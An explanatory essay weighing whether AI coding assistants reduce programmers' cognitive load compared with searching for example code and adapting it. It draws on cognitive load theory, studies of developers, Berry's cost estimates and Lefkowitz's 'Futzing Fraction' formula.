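# Does AI Coding Assistance Lower Cognitive Load Compared with Searching for Code and Adapting It?

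## The two ways of working and the meaning of cognitive load

AI-assisted programming is writing software with code that a language model proposes. A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text and generates new text, including working code, in response to a request in ordinary words. Programmers use these models through completion in the editor, which suggests the next few lines as they type, through a chat window, or through agents that carry out a whole task. In search-and-adapt, an older workflow that is still common, programmers search the web or the documentation, choose an example and change it to fit their own program. In both workflows, the programmer has to decide whether code from another source is right.

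Programmers disagree about how much work AI coding assistance saves. In June 2025 the developer Miguel Grinberg wrote that reviewing other people's code takes him at least as long as writing the code himself. On the discussion site Hacker News, the user tptacek, who had spent years reading code closely for security flaws, quoted the sentence and said it was about right for their own work too. The claim in dispute is a little different from Grinberg's, because few people write code for an unfamiliar library from memory. It holds that a programmer who wants to be equally sure of the result spends as much effort requesting and checking AI-written code as finding an example by search and adapting it. The condition "equally sure" matters because anyone can save effort by checking less.

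The question now concerns most developers. *A look back before we look forward* (2026), from the programming question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, reports that 44% of developers used AI tools in 2023, 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025. The figures come from the site's own yearly survey, and Our World in Data cautions that frequent visitors to the site are more likely to see the survey, so developers in general may differ.

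The claim bears on what the tools are worth to employers. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* points out that an agent can produce a thousand lines in less time than a person needs to read a paragraph, and that people read no faster than before. Depierre (2026), in *Reviewing AI Code Is Not A Viable Argument*, concludes that the capacity of human reviewers limits the gain. If checking AI code takes as much effort as adapting found code, a firm gains only where its staff check less, which may lead to faults later. For programmers, the claim bears on how tired they are at the end of the day and what they learn. Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time* reports researchers' warning that using AI merely to finish quickly, under pressure at work, could harm engineers' professional development.

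### Search-and-adapt, step by step

Suppose a programmer is using pandas, a Python library for handling tables, for the first time to load 5,000 customer orders from a CSV (comma-separated values) file. A CSV file is a plain-text table in which each line is a row and commas separate the cells. Each row should have five cells: order number, customer, address, date and amount. But about forty rows have six, because they contain an address such as "14 Mill Lane, Leeds" without the quotation marks that would make its comma part of the text. The pandas reading function stops with an error at line 312, where it finds six cells instead of five.

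She pastes the error message into a search engine (query) and looks down a page of forum threads, tutorials and documentation (scan). She opens three links and checks which ones apply to her problem (judge relevance); one is about files that use semicolons. The most promising answer recommends a setting called `error_bad_lines`. She studies the answer (read), tries the setting, and gets a new error because the pandas developers have removed that setting since the answer was written. The documentation gives its replacement, `on_bad_lines`. She copies the line, puts in her own file name and chooses the option "skip" (adapt). Then she runs the program (run), and the file loads.

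The file loads because "skip" drops every malformed row, so forty orders are missing and no warning appears. She finds out only if she compares the table's row count with the file's line count. To fix the problem properly, she needs a small function that joins the two halves of each address back together, and she has to return to the documentation to write it.

In practice, programmers are less orderly than this. Brandt, Guo and colleagues (2009), in *Two Studies of Opportunistic Programming*, watched 20 Stanford students build a web chat room with five required features. The students spent an average of 19% of their programming time on the web (25.5 of 135 minutes), spread over 18 visits. The shortest half of the visits, each under 47 seconds, made up 14% of the time online, while the longest tenth made up 41%.

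Web visits varied in length because students searched for different purposes. Students who were learning an unfamiliar technique described their problem in ordinary words, refined the query with terms they saw in the results, then opened several pages at once and skimmed them, sometimes judging a page by how much advertising it had. These visits could last tens of minutes. Students who partly knew the answer and needed to clarify it finished in about a minute. Others only needed a reminder of exact spelling or word order, and sometimes found it in the list of results without opening a page. One participant had copied the same few lines for connecting to a database "hundreds of times" and never learned them, because he "knew it would always be there".

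To see whether this held outside the laboratory, Brandt and colleagues examined 101,289 queries made over a month on Adobe's website for developers. They classified a sample of search sessions by hand, and of the 252 whose purpose they could identify, 78% looked like reminders and 22% like learning. The sample came from people who had searched the site at least ten times that month, so it probably includes few newcomers. Even so, the result suggests that everyday searches usually take little mental effort. The CSV task takes more effort than most because it involves an unfamiliar library.

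The students copied and pasted roughly a third of the code in their projects, about ten lines at a time. Those who were learning usually ran the copied code immediately. One pasted four lines, deleted two, changed some names and values and tested the result within 90 seconds, without knowing what every part did. Those who were clarifying tended to trust the snippet and move on without testing it. The snippets were usually correct, but the students often made mistakes while adapting them, such as renaming a variable in one place but not another. When the bug appeared later, they looked for it in whatever they had written most recently. One student fixed an error with a correction from a message board and never fully understood the cause.

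Programmers therefore used unchecked code well before language models, and it would be unfair to compare diligent checking of AI output with casual copying from the web. The study is a limited baseline because the participants were students, Brandt and colleagues told them to treat the work as a hobby project, and nobody measured mental load. The 19% also leaves out the time participants spent in the editor adapting what they had found.

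### The same task with an assistant

With a chat assistant, the programmer pastes in the error message, one good row and one bad row, and asks for code that loads the whole file (prompt). She waits a few seconds (wait). The assistant returns a short explanation and perhaps fifteen lines of code, including a function that joins the third and fourth cells of any row that has six, and she reads them (read).

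Now she has to decide whether to believe them (check). The code runs, and the table has 5,000 rows. But the function assumes that the stray comma is always in the address. If a customer is listed as "Harris, Jones Ltd", half of the company's name ends up in the address column, yet the row count is still correct and no error appears. She will catch this only by looking at the repaired rows or by noticing the assumption when she reads the code. She then changes the code or asks for a better version (repair). A function she had adapted from a forum answer could contain the same mistake.

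A coding agent takes over running the code and much of the work of fixing it. According to the developer Willison, the agent writes code, executes and tests it, inspects the errors, and keeps editing until it reaches a loosely defined goal. The programmer then checks a whole change, which may span several files, and may never have seen the steps that led to it.

| What has to happen | Search-and-adapt | Chat assistant |
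|---|---|---|
| State the problem | Query: a few words or the error message | Prompt: the error, sample rows, the wish |
| Obtain candidate code | Scan the results | Wait |
| Choose a candidate | Judge relevance | Little to do, as there is usually one answer |
| Understand it | Read an example for somebody else's file | Read code for this file |
| Make it fit | Adapt | Repair whatever the check turned up |
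| Decide whether it is right | Run, and compare with the intent | Check: read again, run, test, compare |

The claim now becomes a comparison of two sums:

*search-and-adapt = query + scan + judge + read + adapt + run*

*chat assistant = prompt + wait + read + check + repair*

If writing a prompt takes about as much mental effort as writing a search query, and reading takes the same effort in both ways of working, then the claim is true only if waiting, checking and repairing with an assistant together take at least as much effort as scanning, judging, adapting and running when searching.

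These terms vary in size. Judging relevance is hard for a newcomer to pandas but takes almost no effort for someone who knows which documentation page to open. The effort of checking tends to grow with the length of the code, and an assistant can easily return more code than the task needs. How much checking is needed also depends on the stakes. After accepting Grinberg's estimate, tptacek added that simple, rote code does not need such careful reading. A fair test has to hold the task, the person's experience and the required confidence constant and then see which sum is larger.

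The steps are also harder to separate in real sessions. *Towards Decoding Developer Cognition in the Age of AI Assistants* (Al Haque, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes a planned experiment in which developers would watch recordings of their own work and label each stretch with one of twelve states. These include writing a prompt, waiting, verifying a suggestion, editing it, debugging and looking up documentation, so an AI-assisted session can contain parts of search-and-adapt. Another state is accepting a suggestion with the intention of verifying it later. A developer who does this has only postponed the work of checking, and a measurement that ends when the code first runs will leave that work out.

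### What cognitive load means

This comparison is about mental effort, which time alone doesn't measure. An hour of tracing a fault through unfamiliar code takes more effort than an hour of copying out a list. Psychologists call the demand that a task places on working memory its cognitive load. Working memory is where people hold what they are thinking about. It holds only a little at once, and when a task overfills it, both performance and learning suffer. INNOQ's *Understanding AI Coding Patterns Through Cognitive Load Theory* gives a plain account of cognitive load theory, which the educational psychologist John Sweller developed.

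Sweller distinguished load by its source. Intrinsic load comes from the problem itself. In the CSV task, it includes understanding that a comma can be either a divider or part of an address, and working out how a program could tell which. Extraneous load comes from the way information or tools are presented, such as the obsolete setting in the forum answer, the page about semicolons, and the switching between tabs and editor. An assistant can also add extraneous load, for example through a wordy explanation or code in an unfamiliar style. The line between the two shifts with experience, because a person who already knows the library never meets some of these obstacles.

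The theory also includes germane load, the productive effort of building lasting understanding. It draws on the same limited capacity, so a confusing tool leaves less room for it. Because some load is productive, lower load is not always better. A programmer who works out why the rows broke carries more load than one who pastes in a fix, but she will recognise the problem next month. White, Rose and colleagues (2026) likewise note in *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* that a higher load reading in their experiment can be a sign of engagement that helps people remember.

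Before AI assistants became common, researchers used cognitive load theory to study how programmers search. Wilson (2021), in *Exploring Programmers' API Learning Processes*, reviewed an observational study of how people learn an API, the set of functions that a library offers to other programs. That study combined the theory with research on how people forage for information and how they use notes and sketches as external memory.

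Time, felt effort and measured load are easy to confuse. Time is how long the task takes, felt effort is how hard the person says it was, and measured load is what an instrument records while the person works, whether or not the person notices anything. One can change without the others. On Hacker News, jumploops, a heavy user of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, reported that the tool's main benefit had been relief from repetitive strain injury, and that the time savings were mostly exaggerated "even if it feels faster in the moment". One person's impression proves little, but it shows how a tool could reduce strain on the hands and feel faster while saving almost no time.

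Load also differs from time in that it is the level of mental effort at a given moment. Ten minutes of concentrated checking can tire a person as much as half an hour of browsing, and an average over the whole session may hide a short peak when working memory was full. Comparing the two ways of working by minutes could therefore give the opposite answer from comparing them by effort.

### How researchers measure it

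Studies of programmers repeatedly use four instruments to measure cognitive load. As used in these studies, none can distinguish intrinsic from extraneous load, so researchers have to infer the source of the load from the design of the experiment.

NASA-TLX is a questionnaire on which people rate a task they have just finished for mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. It records only the effort they noticed and still remember at the end, so ratings can stay flat while measured load rises, as happened in the experiment by White and colleagues.

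The detection-response task comes from research on distracted driving and measures cognitive load during the work. In the version that White and colleagues used, a small motor on the shoulder or arm vibrates every three to five seconds, and the participant presses a button on the thumb. People respond more slowly when their cognitive load is higher. The researchers discard responses faster than a tenth of a second as accidental and count a response as missed after two and a half seconds. The task is harder to use in programming because typing also delays the button press, regardless of cognitive load. White and colleagues therefore excluded the periods when people typed, all of which were in the AI condition, and calculated that including them would have made the AI's effect look larger. As a result, the task doesn't measure load while someone types a prompt, and writing one's own code involves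 much more typing.

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through sensors on the scalp. *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (Burelli, Calefato and colleagues, 2026) compared the strength of two brain rhythms, theta and alpha, and treated a lower theta-to-alpha ratio as a sign of weaker mental engagement. EEG equipment is expensive, takes skill to calibrate, and picks up interference that can hide small differences.

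Eye tracking uses a camera to record where people look, for how long, how their eyes jump between places on the screen, and how wide their pupils are, since pupils widen under mental demand. Pupils also widen in dim light, which is one reason Al Haque and colleagues planned to keep the lighting constant. Eye tracking can show that a programmer's eyes rested on the function that joins the address cells, but not whether she noticed the assumption inside it.

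## The argument that checking AI code costs as much as writing it

The case that AI saves programmers no effort begins with responsibility. Grinberg answers for the code in his projects whoever wrote it, so he refuses to add AI-written code until he understands it well enough to change it later. Since reviewing takes him at least as long as writing, he concludes that the tools do not make him faster. Set out as premises, the argument runs:

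1. A programmer is responsible for the code she puts into a program.
2. Being responsible for code means understanding it as fully as if she had written it.
3. Understanding code that somebody else wrote takes at least as much work as writing it.

If all of this is true, an assistant saves her no effort, because reading the code takes as much effort as writing it would have. This holds even if the assistant makes no mistakes, since she cannot know that the code is perfect until she has studied it. Depierre agrees that reviewing would take just as much effort if the assistants were extremely good. He wrote his essay nearly a year before he published it in July 2026, and the tools improved a great deal in between, but on his reasoning the improvement does not make reviewing any easier.

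The demand that programmers fully understand AI-written code seems too strong. Programmers rarely read the machine code that compilers produce, because compilers so seldom get it wrong. How much a responsible programmer has to read depends partly on how often reading finds a mistake, so the demand weakens as the tools get better. How far it weakens depends on the error rate for the kind of work being done.

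In some cases, though, only full understanding of the code would have been enough. In *Why I don't use AI coding tools (and why science agrees)* (2026), a developer with some 27 years' experience describes asking Claude, Anthropic's model, to write matrix arithmetic for moving, rotating and scaling, which he finds hard. After much back and forth, the code had no visible bugs. He mostly followed the logic, though the order of the operations looked odd to him. Then the requirements changed slightly and the code broke. More prompting did not fix it, so he rewrote it by hand. He found that the order had been wrong from the start but had given right answers by coincidence, so running the code had not exposed the fault. He concludes, much as Grinberg does, that by the time you have understood the AI's code, you "might as well write it yourself".

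### Why reading should be as hard as writing

Most of the dispute is over the claim that understanding somebody else's code takes as much work as writing it. On the social network of kernel.org, the home of Linux development, the user mary argued that people who generate code because they don't know how to write it cannot review it either, unless they first make an effort "equivalent to writing it yourself". Someone replied that people read faster than they type.

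The reply is a little glib, since typing is a small part of programming, but a better version of it is that recognising a right answer can be much easier than finding one. In the CSV task, the programmer can print the forty repaired rows and check them in a couple of minutes, even if she couldn't have written the function that repaired them. That is enough if she needs the file once. If the function has to run unattended on next month's orders, she can't infer much from those forty rows about how it will handle new ones, so she has to study the code. So mary's claim is plausible for code that has to keep working, but weak for code whose output a person can inspect.

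The computer scientist Diomidis Spinellis goes further, arguing in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* (2026) that a programmer needs to understand the system better when working with AI than without it. Someone who changes unfamiliar code by hand without understanding it will fail and notice the failure, which Spinellis calls a control gate. A reviewer of an AI-written change that has already passed the automatic tests has no such gate, so she has to judge for herself whether she has understood the code, and people are poor at that. Spinellis cites the illusion of explanatory depth, the finding that people think they understand how devices such as can openers and sewing machines work until somebody asks them to explain. He adds that a language model's faulty code tends to look plausible, and that people are inclined to trust automated suggestions.

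Spinellis infers what reviewers probably do from general psychology and from how language models work. He offers no measurements of people reviewing AI code. Programmers also seem to accept code they don't fully understand more often than he allows. Brandt's students pasted in such code and carried on with working programs. Spinellis would call this hacking, not programming, and he expects it to lead nowhere quickly, but it worked for the students' project, a chat room with five features.

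The argument is difficult to apply to search, because Grinberg and the others compare AI with writing code oneself, and a forum answer is also someone else's code. If responsibility demands full understanding, a programmer who searches has to study what she copies just as thoroughly. The two ways of working then differ in how much of the finished code she didn't write. Brandt's students copied roughly a third of theirs and wrote the rest, whereas with a chat assistant nearly all of it may come from the model. By this argument, searching and adapting takes less effort than using AI only to the extent that she gains understanding while adapting, though she may also have less to read if she copies ten lines where an assistant would produce fifty.

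Depierre says he would change his mind if researchers measured how many defects reviewers find in AI-written code, how fast they find them, and how much of it they can review in a day, or if they showed that reviewing it differs so much from reviewing a colleague's code that the older findings do not apply. He thinks the few results so far support his current view. He also objects to enthusiasts recommending AI for scripts in Bash, a command language for Unix systems, because a single misplaced character there can delete a computer's files and is hardest for reviewers to spot.

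### Berry's stronger hypothesis

Daniel Berry, who teaches requirements engineering at the University of Waterloo, thinks that AI-written code costs more than code written by hand. Berry, in *The True Cost of AI Assistance to Programming of Software*, an article that appeared in 2026, starts from a story he tells his students. A boss orders the programmers to start coding while he finds out what the customer wants. Berry asks how much of such code people later had to change, and settles on a cautious 10%. He then assumes that correcting a piece of code costs ten times what writing it correctly in the first place would have cost. The head start therefore doubles the bill:

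*0.10 × 10 = 1 times the cost of writing the program, on top of writing it*

When he read that about a quarter of the code from ChatGPT was wrong, he did the same sum:

*0.25 × 10 = 2.5 times the cost of writing the program by hand*

Berry expects the true figure to be even higher, because the tenfold figure comes from people correcting their own team's code, which they already know. Someone correcting AI output has to study it first, without knowing where the faults are or whether there are any. In an abstract for a talk of the same title, he estimates that half of the AI code is wrong and that correcting it takes five times as much work as writing it by hand. Doubling either of these rough estimates doubles the result, so the result is no more reliable than they are.

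The formal hypothesis is narrower than either sum. It states that people spend significantly more time correcting code that a language model generated for a set of requirements than correcting code they wrote themselves for the same requirements. It leaves out the time spent writing. Suppose a program takes 60 minutes to write by hand and 15 to correct, while the AI version takes 5 minutes to request and 40 to correct. Berry's hypothesis would be true, but the programmer would still finish in 45 minutes instead of 75. Berry recognizes this and supposes in a footnote that the extra correction time might about equal the writing time saved, which is the equal-effort claim again.

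### Whether the tenfold cost carries over

The tenfold figure comes from studies of requirements defects, which are mistakes about what a system should do. Berry takes it from a table that NASA researchers compiled, in which the median cost of such a defect rises from 1 at the requirements stage to 10 during coding and about 50 in testing.

*Error Cost Escalation Through the Project Life Cycle* (Stecklein, Dabney and colleagues, 2004) defines 1 in that table as the cost of fixing the error during the requirements phase, when a fix may mean rewriting a sentence in a document. Berry misreads the 10 as ten times the cost of writing the code. If correcting a sentence in the specification takes six minutes, the table implies that fixing the same mistake during coding takes an hour. It doesn't show how that hour compares with the time it took to write the code, which may have been a morning. The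 paper also concerns large spacecraft, military aircraft and small satellites, where a late change can mean rebuilding hardware.

The table's older sources are weak. Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, traced all nine and found that only one, a 1981 book by the engineer Barry Boehm, rested on real project data. Several of the others were made-up examples. Boehm's figure for the coding stage is also 10, so the median doesn't change, but his data come from large systems of the 1970s. Berry adds newer rows, including one from a five-year automotive project at Bosch that gives 4.9 for the coding stage. With that number, his sum comes to 1.2 instead of 2.5.

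Menzies and colleagues then looked for the escalation in 171 projects from 2006 to 2014, with over 47,000 logged defects, and mostly did not find it. Requirements defects took a median of 13 minutes to resolve whether the team caught them in a requirements review or a code inspection. The median was 33 minutes in integration testing, but the times varied so much that the difference was not statistically significant. The study makes a factor of ten a poor default, but it does not show that late repairs are always quick, because these teams followed a disciplined method with inspections at every stage and the data stop before delivery to customers.

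Faults in AI output also may not resemble requirements defects. Requirements defects are supposed to take a long time to fix because they spread. One wrong sentence in a specification can lead to hundreds of lines of code, dozens of tests and pages of manual. A fault that the programmer finds five minutes after the model produced it has not spread, so it is closer to an ordinary coding mistake caught in code review, for which the median time in the 171 projects was 10 minutes. The analogy works better when the assistant fills a gap in the request with a guess, as with the function that assumed the stray comma was always in the address, and nobody notices until weeks of other work depend on it.

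Berry's figure of a quarter also has problems. In *Refining ChatGPT-Generated Code*, one of the two studies Berry cites for it, Liu, Le-Cong and colleagues (2023) asked the March 2023 version of ChatGPT to solve 2,033 exercises in both Python and Java. The exercises came from LeetCode, a site where programmers practise for job interviews. Of the 4,066 programs, 1,082 (27%) gave wrong output, and another 177 failed to compile or crashed. The 27% is a share of programs, but Berry's calculation needs the share of the code that has to change. One of the failures was a function of about ten lines that calculated an average and returned 2 instead of 2.375 because the division rounded down. Fixing it means changing one line, but Berry's method would count the repair as ten times the work of writing the whole function.

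In Berry's favour, LeetCode's own tests found that error without any effort from the programmer, who would have to find it at work. Liu and colleagues point out that someone who doesn't know Python well could easily miss it. The Python solutions also failed far more often as difficulty rose, passing 89% of the easy exercises and 40% of the hard ones. But the model is several generations old, and a quarter is no longer a fair estimate for exercises of this size.

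Berry also collects reports from practice. The most detailed comes from Saranyan Vigraham, a director of engineering at Meta, who increased AI's share of the work across eight development tasks from about 10% to about 80%. Once AI did more than half the work, there were more bugs and fixing them took longer. By Berry's own reconstruction, however, Vigraham had arranged the tasks so that AI did most of the work on the hardest ones. Because difficulty and AI share rose together, it is impossible to tell which caused the bugs.

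Berry doubts that a sound experiment is possible, because a program small enough for a three-hour session is unlike industrial software and nobody will pay to build a large one many times over. One study, *Echoes of AI* (2025), has come fairly close. Developers working by hand changed programs that others had written with or without AI, and the earlier use of AI made no clear difference. The study tests whether AI code is harder to work on than another person's code, whereas Berry compares AI code with one's own, which is a harder test for the AI.

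### The Futzing Fraction

The Python programmer Glyph Lefkowitz put the dispute into a formula in August 2025, in a blog post called *The Futzing Fraction* (2025). To futz is to fiddle about without much result. He uses these quantities, all in minutes except P:

- *H*: the time the task takes a person without AI
- *W*: the time to write one prompt
- *I*: the time the model takes to answer (inference)
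- *C*: the time to check one answer
- *P*: the probability that an answer is good enough to finish the task
- *E*: the price of one answer, converted into the working time that the same money would buy

Each attempt costs W + I + C + E, whether it succeeds or not, because the programmer only finds out by checking. If every attempt succeeds with probability P, she will need 1/P attempts on average: two if P is a half, three if it is a third. The expected time with AI is therefore (W + I + C + E) / P, and dividing by H compares it with working alone:

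*FF = (W + I + C + E) / (P × H)*

The assistant saves time if the fraction is below 1 and wastes time if it is above 1. Lefkowitz first tries numbers that he calls absurdly kind to AI. Each attempt at a 45-minute task takes five minutes of prompting, one of waiting and five of checking, at a price worth about a second of somebody's time. The fraction is 0.49 with two attempts, 0.73 with three, 0.98 with four and 1.22 with five, so even with these numbers the assistant wastes time if it needs five attempts.

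E is usually tiny for a single chat answer, so leave it out and take a 30-minute task with W = 3, I = 2 and P = 0.6. If checking takes 10 minutes, the fraction is 15 / 18, or 0.83, and the programmer saves about five minutes. If checking takes 20 minutes, it is 25 / 18, or 1.39, and she loses almost twelve. Setting the fraction to 1 and solving for C gives the most that checking may cost:

*C = (P × H) − W − I = 18 − 5 = 13 minutes*

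The better the model, the more checking she can afford:

| Chance that an answer is good enough (P) | Break-even checking time (C) | Share of the 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4 minutes | 13% |
| 0.6 | 13 minutes | 43% |
| 0.9 | 22 minutes | 73% |
| 1.0 | 25 minutes | 83% |

If checking takes as long as writing, as Grinberg's equal-effort argument claims, then C = H and the fraction becomes (W + I + H) / (P × H). The numerator is larger than H and the denominator is at most H, so the result is above 1 for every possible P. Even with a flawless model, it is 35 / 30, or 1.17. The result depends heavily on C, and at P = 0.6 the programmer already loses time when checking takes half as long as writing.

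The same algebra works for search if H is the time it takes to find and adapt an example. If that takes 20 minutes and writing from scratch takes 30, the break-even checking time at P = 0.6 falls from 13 minutes to 7. AI code therefore has to be checked faster to save time over search than to save time over writing from scratch.

Lefkowitz measured neither C nor P, and warns against guessing them. He compares prompting to playing a slot machine, because people remember the ten-minute prompt that did four hours' work and forget the six hours of ten-minute prompts before it. He expects intuitive estimates of C to be too low and those of P too high, and recommends setting a time limit before starting. The warning is sensible, but it also applies to a sceptic's intuitive estimate that checking takes as long as writing.

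### What the formula leaves out

Lefkowitz's formula allows for only one response to a bad answer, which is to prompt again and check the new answer from scratch. His later post *What Is Code Review For?* makes the cost of this plain: a programmer who has the code generated again must review all of it again. But she often has a cheaper way out, because she can repair what she has. If R is the time a repair takes, including testing it, the expected time becomes

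*W + I + C + (1 − P) × R*

In the 30-minute task with 20 minutes of checking, a five-minute repair brings the expected time to 27 minutes, so the assistant now saves a little time. Retrying would have taken about 42 minutes. With the same checking time, AI can therefore save or lose time, depending on what happens after a failure. The equal-effort claim still holds, however, because if C equals H, the total is above H before any repair begins.

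Berry's estimate also includes more repair time than a programmer needs to spend. In these terms, he assumes that P is 0.75 and R is ten times H, so a failed 30-minute task takes five hours to fix. The programmer could instead delete the code and write her own in 30 minutes, and Berry himself tells his students to throw buggy code away and start again. But she has to be willing to do this, and he says that managers never are. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) describes a related reluctance in one user of a coding agent, who accepted output despite doubting it because the tokens, the units of text for which AI providers charge, were already spent. Some other participants gave up on the agent and fixed the code by hand.

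*Beyond Code Generation* (2026) proposes a measure called the Verification Tax, which counts review and rework separately. It adds the costs of automatic testing, review, security checks and rework, and divides the total by the cost of generating the code. A firm can use it to see where its money goes after generation, but not whether AI saved anything, because the formula does not include H.

Errors that slip past the check are a more serious omission. If the programmer in the example skims for three minutes instead of reading for ten, the fraction improves from 0.83 to 0.44, but the formula doesn't count the faults she missed. Lefkowitz acknowledges this problem and gives an example. A junior developer accepts a wrong explanation of the system and builds on it, and eventually a senior colleague has to untangle both the code and the misunderstanding, which takes up both people's time at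 once. Those hours belong in C, but they come weeks later and are probably logged by someone else.

The formula also counts all waiting time as the programmer's own. This hardly matters for a chat answer that takes a few seconds, but it matters a lot for a coding agent that works for 20 minutes. With W = 3, C = 10 and P = 0.6, the formula gives 1.83 for the 30-minute task if she watches the agent work and 0.72 if she spends the whole wait on other useful work. The real figure is probably in between, because she has to get back into the task when she returns.

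Every term is in minutes, but the dispute is partly about effort. One could weight each minute by how demanding it is. If a minute of checking takes twice the mental effort of a minute of anything else in the task, the break-even point in the example drops from 13 minutes to 6.5. A programmer who checks for ten minutes would then finish sooner than she would have without the assistant, but with more mental effort. If checking is easier than the rest of the task, the break-even point rises above 13 minutes.

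## The argument that AI assistance lowers the load

People who say that AI makes programming less effort mostly agree with Grinberg that programmers are responsible for their code. Thomas Ptacek, who posted as tptacek in the Hacker News thread, writes in his June 2025 essay *My AI Skeptic Friends Are All Nuts* (extracts in Willison, 2025), "You've always been responsible for what you merge". Ptacek and the others disagree with Grinberg about how well programmers must understand code to take responsibility for it, and how much work that understanding takes. Some also think he compares AI with the wrong alternative.

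### Search results need checking too

The programmer with the broken CSV file has unfamiliar code to check whether it comes from a forum answer or an assistant. A commenter in *the dangers of vibe coding*, a discussion on the site Tildes, hopes that programmers will understand every line AI gives them, and calls this the same care they should take with code from Stack Overflow.

On this view, the two sums from the start of the comparison were too kind to searching. The search side ended with a quick "run", while the assistant side ended with a full check and repairs. If she checks and repairs found code just as thoroughly, those terms appear on both sides and cancel, and so does reading. That leaves:

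*search-and-adapt = query + scan + judge + adapt*

*chat assistant = prompt + wait*

A proponent of this argument can accept all of Grinberg's premises and reject only his choice of writing code by hand as the alternative to AI assistance. Brandt's students often made mistakes when adapting code, so a model that writes code for a programmer's own file may spare her some repairs.

Checking cancels out of the comparison only if both methods leave the same amount of code to check. Suppose that finding and adapting an example takes ten minutes, prompting the assistant and waiting for its answer takes two, and checking takes half a minute per line. The assistant then saves eight minutes before checking, so it is faster overall unless its answer is at least sixteen lines longer than the adapted example.

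A forum answer also comes with votes, comments and a date. A commenter in the Hacker News discussion of a March 2025 post by Willison argued that public code with many users is less likely to have bugs than code a model has just produced for one person. That is probably true on average, but popularity doesn't protect much against bugs. xmodem, another Hacker News user, once helped review thousands of snippets across about a hundred services after an auditor scanned a start-up's code. The company had more than one copy of the most-copied snippet in Stack Overflow's history, which turned out to have a bug. Careful programmers therefore have to check code from either source, but someone who used to paste without looking and now reads everything the assistant returns may well be working harder than before.

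### Fewer things to look up

Much of the remaining work in searching for code is routine, such as wording queries, skimming pages and recalling syntax. In *Here's how I use LLMs to help me write code*, Willison (2025) describes wanting a function that downloads a database, refuses files over a size limit and checks that the data are sound. He estimated that looking up the details and getting it to work would take him most of 15 minutes. Instead he typed a request of about a hundred words, and Claude returned the function in 15 seconds. He argues that describing code can be quicker than typing it because code has to be correct, whereas English allows shortcuts such as "use that popular HTTP library".

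The comparison overstates the assistant's advantage because the 15 minutes include getting the code to work, while the 15 seconds leave out writing the request and testing the function. Willison says nobody can hand testing over to the machine. Even if writing the request and testing took five minutes, the saving would still be large. Mistakes in a request can also carry over into the code. Willison's request set the size limit at 5 × 1025 × 1025 bytes, presumably meaning 1024. The mistake is harmless here, but checking the code against the request would not have caught it.

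David Crawshaw's *How I program with LLMs* (2025) addresses effort more directly. Crawshaw moves between languages and is "constantly forgetting and relearning" them. After about eleven in the morning, he often knows what to write but lacks the energy to open a new file and look up the libraries. A model gives him a first draft, and he often finds fixing its mistakes "a lot easier than starting from scratch". For small questions, such as how to make a web button transparent, he gets a far better answer from a model than by searching and picking the details out of a page, though he notes that models, like people, are sometimes wrong.

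Ptacek describes the same relief. Daring Fireball's *Thomas Ptacek* (2025) quotes a passage in which he dreads the "bookkeeping and Googling and dependency drama" of a new project (dependencies are the outside libraries that a program needs). In Sweller's terms, all of this is extraneous load, so an assistant that removes it leaves the programmer more attention for the problem. Crawshaw warns that his advice will not help people who spend most of their time proving an algorithm secure and little of it writing code.

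Programmers who use AI assistants still do some searching. A model's training data stop at some date, so one trained before the pandas developers removed `error_bad_lines` could recommend it just as the old forum answer did. Willison prefers long-established libraries for this reason, and researches newer ones himself. Agents that search the web reduce the problem but don't always remove it. When Willison had Claude Code set up automatic publishing for a website, two publishing jobs ran at once. He gave up on the model and read the documentation, which didn't help, then found the cause on a settings page.

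### Recognising a right answer

Three months before Grinberg's essay, Willison (2025) answered people who said they could have written the code faster than they could review it. His *Hallucinations in code are the least dangerous form of LLM mistakes* starts from a different complaint, that developers had lost confidence in models that called functions or used whole libraries that do not exist. He thinks these mistakes do the least harm because the program stops with an error, which the programmer can paste back into the model. The dangerous mistakes let the program run, and tidy names and convincing comments can lull a reader into missing them. He therefore tells programmers to run the code and try it out, since neither careful reading nor automated tests can prove that it works.

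He says that people who could have written the code faster have neglected the skill of reading other people's code and should practise it. He rejects the premise that understanding someone else's code takes as much work as writing it, at least for practised readers.

Crawshaw gives an example of how many errors running the code can catch. He asked a model for a Go program that estimates quartiles, the values that split sorted data into quarters, from a sample of a long stream of numbers. The first version did not compile because it set a variable and never used it. A test meant to feed it random inputs used a type of input that Go does not allow. He deleted the unused line himself and pasted the other error back, and the model corrected the test. From a rough look through his recent chats, he estimates that after an error message from a tool, the model makes useful progress without his help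 more than 80% of the time and fixes the problem entirely about half the time.

The model had also made up the expected answers in its tests. So Crawshaw asked for the simplest possible calculation of exact quartiles, and for tests that compare the sampler with it. A person can check the simple version quickly, and the computer can then check the sampler against it. Here, recognising a right answer is much easier than producing one. But this method needs a simple version of the same calculation, which many programs don't have.

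In *Yes, Hallucinations are the "Least Dangerous"—Exactly*, Krycho accepts Willison's account but draws the opposite lesson. He argues that if a model gets wrong something a computer can look up, it will certainly get subtler things wrong, so a developer who loses confidence at the first invented function has reacted sensibly. He leaves open whether models help professionals, but says they could help only someone who expects errors in every piece of code. Such a person checks carefully, and the time spent checking determines Lefkowitz's fraction.

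"Certainly" is too strong, because a model could be bad at remembering names and good at logic. But the invented functions at least warned programmers that the code might also contain subtle mistakes. Many agents now run their code and correct invented functions and similar errors before the programmer sees them, so the programmer loses that warning whether or not subtle mistakes have become rarer.

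Commenters in the Hacker News discussion identified a gap in the point about libraries. An attacker who notices that models invent a particular library name can publish malicious software under that name. If a programmer installs the library, her program runs without an error but also runs the malicious code.

Others there rejected the advice to practise reviewing. A reviewer who knows a colleague knows how far to trust them and can work out what they were trying to do. A model may have had no intention to reconstruct, and one commenter noted that writing the code oneself avoids having to try. This is a good answer to Willison, who was comparing reading with writing, but it is weaker when AI is compared with search, because the author of code found that way is usually a stranger too. Crawshaw also sees an advantage in having no colleague to offend. He can ask a model to rewrite all its tests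 to be easier to read and have them in a minute, whereas asking a person would mean days of argument.

### Rote code

Ptacek accepts Grinberg's estimate for close reading but disagrees that responsibility always requires such reading. He writes in his essay that most code on most projects is tedious, and he said on Hacker News that he can tell at a glance whether a routine Go function is what it should be.

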